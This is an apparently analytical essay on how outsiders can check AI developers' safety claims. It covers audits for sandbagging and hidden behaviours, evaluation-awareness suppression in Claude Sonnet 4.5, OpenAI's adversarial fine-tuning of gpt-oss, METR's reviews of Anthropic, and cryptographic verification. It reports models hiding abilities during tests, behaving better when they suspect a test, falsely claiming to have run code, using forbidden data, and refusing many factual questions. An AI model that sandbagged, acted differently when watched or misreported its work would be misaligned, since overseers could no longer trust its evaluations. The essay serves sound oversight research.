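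Access to internals hardly helped in another of their tests, which measured how differently a simple classifier treated two groups of people. That difference is a property of the outputs, so querying the classifier more was more useful. The same reasoning applies to many claims about rates. Checking how often a model refuses a set of prompts requires many responses more than access to its activations.

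Auditors who have a model's weights can also investigate it by training it further. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team secretly trained two of five models to sandbag, or hide their abilities during tests. A second team spent up to 160 person-hours trying to identify those two with prompts and tools that read activations, and classified only one of the five models correctly. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

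The training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct example from the test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. An evaluator who wants an upper bound on a model's abilities may not need to know whether it was sandbagging. They can train the model and use the higher score, although Taylor and colleagues warn that real sandbagging may be harder to undo than the kind they planted.

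Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used training to look for hidden tendencies. They trained a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but let only a small fraction of the trainable weights change. The idea is that a model which already has the tendency will need less training to show it openly. They measured this as:

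R = behaviour score with a fraction of the weights trained / behaviour score with all of them trained

Earlier researchers needed a large search to find prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, claim to have run code that it hadn't. The same search found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the weights, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

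With this method, auditors have to guess the behaviour, but they don't have to find the prompt that triggers it. The fraction of weights they train matters, because training too few teaches the model nothing and training too many lets any model learn the behaviour. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

Most of these experiments use behaviours that researchers planted, which may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can depend heavily on how the researchers trained the models. The type of behaviour matters too. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor of medical models found planted racial bias most often, then gender bias, then age bias.

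### Reducing a model's suspicion of tests

Transcripts reveal evaluation awareness only if the model writes that it might be in a test. Developers with access to the model's activations can look for evaluation awareness that doesn't appear in the transcript, reduce it, and see whether the model behaves worse.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes such an experiment. The researchers found that some features related to being tested, including one for "fake or suspicious content", became more active on staged tests as training progressed. They then suppressed these features while the model ran. In one scenario, the normal model refused to use customer data marked "Do Not Use". With the feature for suspicious content suppressed, it used the data and acknowledged that it was breaking the rules.

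The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but suppressing the model's awareness of being evaluated raised it to roughly 8%. This is strong evidence that the 0% was partly due to the model recognising the tests. However, Sonnet 4.5 didn't misbehave more often than the older Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1 in any of the experiments, so its improvement over those models didn't come only from recognising tests.

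The experiment doesn't establish that Sonnet 4.5 was pretending to be good. Anthropic suggests that recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. Suppressing a feature for suspicious content could also make a model less careful, whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

Anthropic therefore checked whether the features predicted behaviour when nobody altered them. It ran an earlier version of the model ten times on each of 100 staged prompts. Even among runs in which the model expressed no suspicion in writing, the features predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance, but they explained only a small part of the variation between runs.

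Newer Claude models recognise tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness in 43% of Anthropic's automated audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 means that the model's activations link its suspicion of being tested to a specific choice it made. cheema criticises the system card for barely estimating how this suspicion changed the model's behaviour. The 43% might include runs in which the model behaved better because it suspected a test and others in which it only worded its answer differently.

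Anthropic could publish each new model's rate of misbehaviour with and without suppression, but outsiders can't rerun the experiment because the weights are closed. They can test the method on open models. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to behave differently during evaluations, which lets researchers check whether suppression reveals a difference they already know is there.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

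People who download gpt-oss-120b can train away its refusals, so OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous further training could make it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that even after adversarial training, the model didn't reach the company's "High" level for biological and chemical risk or for cybersecurity risk. In biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

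Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. They then trained one version on biology tasks with web browsing and another on hacking challenges. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

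On one set of written questions about making biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained version beat the experts' baseline of about 20%. But OpenAI had rated its o3 model below "High", and the retrained version scored lower than o3 on three of the four main biology tests and only one point higher on the fourth. On four further tests run with SecureBio, the retrained version and o3 scored about the same.

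The cybersecurity training made little difference. Every version scored below o3 on the hacking challenges. None of the models, including o3, could complete the simulated network attacks without hints, so those attacks can't be used to rank the models.

OpenAI's conclusion is an upper bound on what gpt-oss-120b can do after further training, so outsiders could refute it by training the model to give novices meaningful help with a known biological weapon. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their scaffolds simple, so others may well get better performance from the model.

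Outsiders can replicate OpenAI's study with their own training and tests, but they can't rerun it exactly. The company didn't release the retrained versions and described the training only in general terms. Some of the training data and test questions are internal, and the biology comparison used a non-public version of o3 with little or no refusal training. Wallace and colleagues also tested a near-final checkpoint, and they note that its scores are not exactly comparable with the released model's.

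OpenAI also claimed that releasing the model would add little to the biological risk from existing open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain those other models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This makes the claim more convincing, because giving those models the same training would probably shrink gpt-oss-120b's lead. But Wallace and colleagues warn that small increases in risk could add up to a large one over a series of releases.

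Published weights have also let other researchers overturn developers' claims that a safeguard would survive further training.

### The model and the product

A company's product may include filters, monitoring and bans for users who misuse it, none of which come with a downloaded model. Someone who studies only the weights can't tell how well these protections work. But a product test may reach a different model from the one the tester intended. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that some requests to Fable 5 in Anthropic's coding tool triggered a safeguard that passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The switch wasn't visible in the answer, so testers had to search separate logs to find out which model had produced it.

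Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as a coding and computer-use agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production. The model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Customers might see more refusals because the product includes those safeguards.

Weights are also poor evidence about training data. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets before training gpt-oss. An outsider can test how well the model answers biology questions, but many different datasets could have produced the same results. A model will sometimes reproduce a passage from its training data, such as a test question, but a question may have been in the data even if the model doesn't reproduce it.

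### When the tested model is not the released one

In April 2025 Meta announced its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The score was the second highest, but it came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, which Meta had not released. Many readers assumed the score belonged to the model they could download, although Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version. When LMArena added the released version, it ranked 32nd.

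The score was accurate, but it was for a different model. LMArena could correct the impression because anyone could run the released weights. Meta didn't release the weights of the experimental version, so outsiders couldn't examine what had made it so popular with voters.

Mismatches between the tested model and the final one are harder to spot when both are closed. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 by testing a snapshot that it calls "Model 3 Early" in another report. The snapshot may have behaved almost exactly like the final model, but readers can't compare the two. A cryptographic proof of which model gave an answer could help even if the weights aren't released.

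### The cost of releasing weights

If outsiders find that an open-weight model is dangerous, the developer can publish a safer version, but it can't recall existing copies or force anyone to update. OpenAI says it compared gpt-oss with models already available partly because there are no meaningful ways to intervene after release. A retest that refuted OpenAI's claim would help governments and other developers prepare, but it would come too late to prevent the release. Giving outside testers de facto white-box access beforehand would let them do much of the same work while the developer could still reconsider the release.

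The developers of the strongest models mostly keep the weights private, partly because those models could do more harm if misused. The claims that matter most are therefore the hardest for outsiders to check in this way. Anyone with enough money and skill can try to refute OpenAI's 2025 claim about gpt-oss-120b, but they can't do the same for its 2026 claim that GPT-6 Astra is not capable enough to help create new biological weapons.

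## When only an outside reviewer sees the evidence

Few readers will see the evidence behind OpenAI's claim that Astra can't help create new biological weapons. But OpenAI could show the evidence to an outside reviewer and let the reviewer publish a verdict. Readers would then know what a named organisation concluded after seeing certain material, and would have to decide how much to trust that conclusion.

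METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. The reviews differ greatly in how much evidence METR saw and how much of it METR could share.

### METR's first reviews of Anthropic

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage leading to catastrophe. METR read the unredacted report, a draft critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team and sample data from alignment tests. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions the argument depended on, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

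METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might do some misaligned reasoning "instinctively", without writing it down, and that Anthropic's tests might not reveal this. METR thought this unlikely.

Anthropic also asked METR to judge the redactions in the public version. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its reasons for removing it were good, whether it had weighed those reasons fairly against the public interest, and whether any redaction affected METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions were small, Anthropic had marked each one in the text, and METR found them reasonable on balance. But METR's agreement that the conclusion also covers Opus 4.1 depends on redacted information, which readers of the public version can't check.

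The review process improved Anthropic's report. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. Readers of the final documents therefore see a better argument than the one Anthropic first made. METR later dealt with this by publishing two reviews, one of the original report and one of the revision, and recommending the first review.

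METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it found several supporting claims weak. It worried that evaluation awareness had distorted the alignment tests, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. METR was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, which any reader could check.

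### The missing survey answer

In May 2026 METR published its review of a different argument, from Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had concluded that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it.

Part of Anthropic's case was a survey of staff who used the model, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that the survey covered 16 people. Correcting one answer out of 16 hardly changes what the survey can establish. If Anthropic had picked the other 15 people at random from its staff and they had all answered "no", the 95% upper limit on the share of staff who would answer "yes" would be 18%, compared with 17% for 16 "no"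 answers.

The miscount is still a good example of why reviewers are useful, since someone who had only Anthropic's summary would probably never have noticed it. METR had larger complaints about the survey, including its small sample, Anthropic's framing and the coarse answer options. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it. METR could have raised that last objection by reading the argument carefully, without seeing any secret evidence.

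METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. A headline saying METR agreed that the risk was very low would have been accurate but would have omitted the finding about the quality of Anthropic's evidence. Readers of any outside review should check whether the reviewer endorsed the conclusion, the argument for it, or both.

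### The November estimate of faster progress

METR had much deeper access for its next large project, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

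The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
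| Alternative ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how difficulty varies across tasks. Changing the assumption about difficulty gives estimates from 1.1 times, which would be almost no acceleration, to 2.9 times. METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

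The 1.4 figure also fits poorly with the headline. METR suggests that earlier figures for Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also exaggerate the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could still see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change in the trend. The scores of unreleased models make that reading hard to defend.

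The overall judgement of "about twice as fast" applies to well-specified tasks, and not everyone on the METR team shared it. It rests partly on evidence other than benchmarks, much of which readers can't see.

The cause of the acceleration is even harder to establish. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, and thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the estimate were accurate, people who set up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for training runs to finish.

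### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether any finding depended significantly on that information.

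METR used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table and notes elsewhere in the text together cover every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions. Readers can use the table to see which conclusions depend on hidden evidence, although METR warns that some redactions are difficult to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

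*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers planning for the next year therefore can't tell which bottlenecks METR considered, why it dismissed them, or whether it overlooked one, such as a shortage of good training tasks.

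METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. A second group of experts with the same access might therefore have reached a different estimate. In the Tamiflu dispute, two teams that could both study the trials disagreed about which patients to count, and readers could follow the argument. Readers couldn't follow a similar disagreement here because the evidence is redacted.

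Earlier METR projects involved much less redaction. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, its employee Lucas Sato listed what METR had redacted: details of an assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. None of this affected METR's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and states that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions unless the text says otherwise. A one-sentence statement like this helps readers judge how much the redactions matter.

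### Two versions of the August risk report

METR's access also let it compare the public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, with a fuller private version. Brinsa quotes both. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

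METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", is true of that number. But nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, and a reader of the public version could reasonably have imagined 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its defence, Anthropic also stated in the private version that the central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

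In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, writing that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

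This comparison is probably the most useful thing METR did for readers. Readers could have criticised the public sentence for being vague, but only someone with both versions could discover that it left out the doubt expressed in the other.

### Why Anthropic withholds the evidence

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to the company's safety work. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic hopes outside evaluators with deep access can report evidence and conclusions on the public's behalf.

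Anthropic said it made the November redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a commercial reason, but it can also be a safety reason for anyone who worries about a race between laboratories. Readers can't tell how much each motive influenced a particular redaction. METR examined Anthropic's redactions in 2025 and agreed with them. This time, according to Brinsa, it recorded Anthropic's reasoning without endorsing it, and noted that readers would have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

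British MPs have tried to get the missing evidence. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business and trade committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not provide the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

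Byrne (2026) answered the same day. He recognised the case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show the report to his committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. The New Jersey court chose a similar solution for TrueAllele's source code. Anthropic's argument about rival developers is much weaker against a confidential copy than against publication. However, a committee would need technical advice to make good use of the material, and every extra reader adds some risk of a leak.

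Evidence can leak from reviewers too. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues also warn that an evaluator who can study a company's safety filters learns how to get around them, and that one who works for several companies might unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. They think companies can manage most of these risks as other industries do, with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and document rooms on company premises.

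### What to look for in a review

An outside review shows that a named party, with stated access, reached a judgement. Readers can also check whether the reviewer's argument makes sense and fits the public evidence, but they can't recompute the result if the decisive evidence is hidden. Five details help readers decide how much to trust the review.

| Detail | METR's November assessment | Why it matters |
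|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal data and about 15 interviews, without trying the unreleased models; Anthropic could decline requests | A reviewer may never learn of evidence that the developer doesn't mention |
| Time | About two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks | A quick review can test the developer's reasoning but not much of its data |
| Payment | None, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work | A paid reviewer may want repeat business |
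| Redaction rights | Anthropic could remove any non-public information | The published evidence may be weaker or more one-sided than the evidence the reviewer saw |
| Right to disclose redactions | METR could state that Anthropic had redacted material and whether findings depended on it | Without this right, readers may take a redacted report for a complete one |

These details can differ between two reviews by the same organisation in the same month. On 20 October 2026, while other METR staff were still working inside Anthropic, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers another part of the August report. The reviewers state that they relied only on Anthropic's internal report and that their review was relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any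 part of the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments.

A developer's power to veto publication can weaken the evidence from even the favourable reviews it publishes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader thinks a safety claim is as likely to be true as false, and that a reviewer would endorse it 95% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. An endorsement then raises the probability that the claim is true to 76% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.30)). But if the developer privately asks three such reviewers and publishes only a favourable review, a false claim will get at least one endorsement 66% of the time, assuming the reviewers err independently. The published endorsement then raises the probability only to 60%. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has done this. A developer could rule it out by announcing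 each review before it starts.

A reviewer's methods matter as much as the time it has. For most of these reviews, METR read documents and asked questions, which is a good way to find gaps in an argument. In a separate project in March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Reading a risk report would probably not have revealed them, because the report could describe only the vulnerabilities Anthropic already knew about.

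### Access levels, assurance levels and audit cards

Several groups have proposed standard ways to describe a review, so that readers don't have to collect these details from footnotes. Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to the model, information about it, and time, then combine the first two into three levels for tests of dangerous capabilities.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
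|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

They designed the levels to define the "appropriate" access that the EU Code of Practice calls for but doesn't specify. In their view, AL1 matches what the Code calls best practice, AL2 the state of the art, and AL3 more innovative methods. Access to the model's internals makes an evaluator more likely to find a hidden capability, and having more time and information reduces the chance of mistaking a faulty test result for evidence that the model is dangerous.

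METR's November assessment doesn't fit any of the levels well. METR saw information that almost no outsider gets, but it didn't ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models. That was reasonable for a study of research speed but would have been a poor choice for a study of whether a model can help build weapons. A single level would hide this, so a reviewer should state the three kinds of access separately.

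*Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) grades how much confidence an audit can justify. Its four AI Assurance Levels run from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification designed to withstand deliberate deception by the company. Almost nothing reviewers do now is designed to withstand such deception. In its 2025 review, METR relied on Anthropic to answer its checklist truthfully and acknowledged that its practices would not have held up against a developer trying to game them. In November, METR had far more data to compare with what staff told it, but Anthropic still supplied that data. Cryptographic methods may eventually make some of this trust unnecessary.

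Audit cards, which Leon Staufer and colleagues proposed in 2025, are simpler. Each card is a short summary, attached to a review, of who the auditors are, what they examined, their methods, their resources and access, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed their work. Most of the existing evaluation reports that Staufer's team examined left out important parts of this information, such as conflicts of interest. A card doesn't fix a weak review, but a reader could use one to distinguish METR's October review from its November assessment in under a minute.

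### How independent is the reviewer?

Under Anthropic's standard, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for the November assessment. It also raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it is unlikely to need Anthropic's money. Operational independence is harder to achieve. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's team works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment, and that the company can still require redactions.

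Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to step aside, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away whatever power it has.

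METR rejected Anthropic's argument in May 2026, disputed Anthropic's reading of its own threshold that November, and disclosed that most of METR's best evidence was missing. An organisation that wanted only to please Anthropic would have done none of these things. Yet in all four of its reviews, from October 2025 and March, May and November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk in question was low. Readers should expect this agreement if the risk really was low, but they would also see it if METR were willing to criticise details and reluctant to reject a main conclusion. METR's record is still too short to show which explanation is right.

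Staffing is also a fair concern. One question at one company took two and a half people eleven weeks, which is about half a year of work for one person.

Rival developers have expertise that small nonprofits may lack. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some outside safeguards relaxed, and both published the results that August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's o3 did better. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more questions but made more mistakes.

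A competitor has a good reason to look for faults, which makes the favourable finding about o3 more believable. But two companies that test each other may also be lenient, since each knows the other will report on its models in turn. The models were already public, so in the exchange neither company saw the other's unreleased models or internal risk estimates, which were central to METR's work in November.

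In all of these arrangements, the developer chooses the reviewer. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. AISI has since published results from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, so the company still works with British testers, but it can decide model by model. A reviewer who knows this has some reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if the reviewer's staff are honest. A legal duty to admit auditors could remove that pressure, but more funding won't.

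## Checking a result without releasing the model or the test

Even if the law required developers to admit auditors, each side would still have to trust the other. An evaluator who tests a closed model usually sends the questions to the developer's servers, so the developer can read a test that was supposed to be private. If the developer hands over the model instead, it has to trust the evaluator not to copy or leak it. Several technical methods reduce how much trust is needed.

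### Why both sides need privacy

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that outside evaluations can't be fully reliable unless both sides can protect their secrets. They define the problem with four sets of information:

- P_M is what the model's owner wants to keep private.
- R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner.
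- P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep private.
- R_M is what the owner needs from the evaluator.

If P_M and R_E overlap, there is a privacy problem. If P_E and R_M overlap as well, the problem is mutual.

Evaluators need to know exactly which checkpoint they tested, but an owner may prefer to keep this vague, partly because it could then use one version for the test and another for the product. Owners, in turn, want assurance that evaluators are staying within agreed limits. They could get it by watching the evaluators, but they would also see the test questions and could then train the model on them.

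Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in some Volkswagen cars detected the official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls properly only during the test. An AI developer usually knows when a test is happening and controls the model throughout, so it wouldn't need to detect the test.

Some companies promise not to store what a customer sends ("zero data retention"), but evaluators can't verify this. Kang (2026) reports in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* that in November 2026 the security company Dragos found evidence of privacy failures at several providers, including on requests marked for zero retention. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, then removed 125 endpoints from its zero-retention list.

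One objection is that evaluators need scrutiny too, and a secret test is hard to criticise. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could vet evaluators, or that only the most sensitive tests should stay secret. Accreditation doesn't answer the objection, because it can't guarantee that a particular test is any good. Another objection is that developers can give more help when evaluators share their plans. After one early audit by METR (then called ARC), Anthropic wrote that it could have helped more if it had known the details of the approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that developers could instead give evaluators more access and information, even if evaluators then spend time rediscovering things the developer already knows. That is a reasonable trade for independence.

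The available methods remove different doubts:

| Method | Doubt it removes | Doubt it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | Someone edited the files after the commitment | Whether the files were honest to begin with |
| Secure hardware | One side copied the other's secrets or changed the agreed test | Whether the hardware is secure, and whether customers get the same model |
| Proof of inference | A different model wrote the answer, or someone altered it | Whether the developer kept the prompts or chose which runs to publish |
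| Statistical identity test | The interface is serving a clearly different model | Small differences, and differences on rare prompts |

### Hash commitments

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. With SHA-256, a common one, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash, or to recover a long, unpredictable file from its hash.

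An evaluator who plans to release a test later can therefore put the prompts, the grading rule and the 90% threshold in one file and publish the file's hash beforehand. Anyone can then hash the released file and check that the two hashes match. This partly answers the objection about secret tests, because critics can eventually examine the original test.

The contents of a short file can be guessed from its hash. If a forecaster publishes the hash of a "yes" or "no" prediction, anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. To prevent this, the forecaster adds a long random string to the prediction before hashing it, and later reveals both.

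Commitments can also stop a developer from redrawing a "random" sample of transcripts until it looks good. Suppose the developer has 1,024 transcripts. It hashes each one, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until a single hash remains, which takes ten rounds and produces a structure called a Merkle tree. The developer publishes the final hash before an outsider chooses which run numbers to see. It then supplies each chosen transcript along with ten other hashes, which let the outsider recalculate the final hash without seeing the remaining transcripts.

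A developer could still invent the transcripts before hashing them. It could also commit to two files, one with a 90% threshold and one with 85%, then reveal whichever suits the result. Readers should therefore look for a public, dated list of every commitment made for a test.

### Secure hardware

Some chips can run a program in a sealed area of memory, called a secure enclave, that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. For the invented refusal test, the procedure would be:

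1. The developer and evaluator agree on a program that loads the model, sends it the prompts, grades the replies and reports a score.
2. The machine loads the program into the enclave, and the chip signs a statement containing the program's hash. Both sides check that the hash matches the program they agreed on.
3. The developer encrypts the weights and the evaluator encrypts the prompts, so that only the program in the enclave can open them.
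4. The program runs the test and releases only the result, "470 of 500", perhaps with a hash of the weights.

The evaluator tests the model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the prompts. With a hash of the weights, the evaluator could also check later whether another test used the same weights.

OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small pilot of this approach, which the nonprofit ran in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The pilot used GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and part of a biology dataset, both already public. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the pilot could run only benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture (the design of its layers) to the evaluator.

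OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports a later trial with assets that needed protecting, and says two organisations can now test a language model while keeping their confidential assets from each other. Google DeepMind and the auditing nonprofit AVERI have also published accounts of the pilots. These accounts are good evidence that the procedure can work when both sides cooperate, but much weaker evidence that it would stop a developer determined to cheat.

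Both sides also have to trust the chip's maker. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which proposes running safety benchmarks in this kind of hardware, acknowledges that dependence and cites BadRAM, a practical attack on such systems that tampers with how a computer addresses its memory. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, doesn't protect against sophisticated physical attacks. A developer that owns the data centre would have physical access to the chip, so a machine run by a neutral third party would be a better choice.

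### Proofs of inference

A proof of inference shows that a particular set of weights produced a particular answer. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that produces these proofs without revealing the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes it as a way for users to detect whether a provider has secretly substituted another model or an attacker has altered the answers.

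The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which works much like a hash. It answers a user's prompt at normal speed, then repeats the calculation, records the steps, and creates a proof that the calculation used the committed weights and produced that answer. The user checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer.

Someone can check a calculation without repeating it. For example, let A be a grid of numbers with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B be a grid with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The provider claims that their product, C, has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). After the provider has committed to C, the checker picks a random pair of numbers, say (1, 2). Multiplying B by this pair gives (17, 23), and multiplying A by that result gives (63, 143). Multiplying C by (1, 2) also gives (63, 143), so the claim passes. If the provider had changed the 50 to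 51, the last result would have been (63, 145) and the check would have failed.

For grids with 6,000 rows and columns, this check takes about 2,000 times less arithmetic than multiplying the grids in full. FlashProve's checks are more elaborate, and they hide the weights from the checker.

### FlashProve's speed and cost

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, the open-weight model whose LMArena score came from a different version. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that committing to the weights took about 39 minutes and that one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. A single H100 then handled about 110 tokens per second. Each proof was about 19 megabytes and took 17 seconds to check on an ordinary 24-thread processor.

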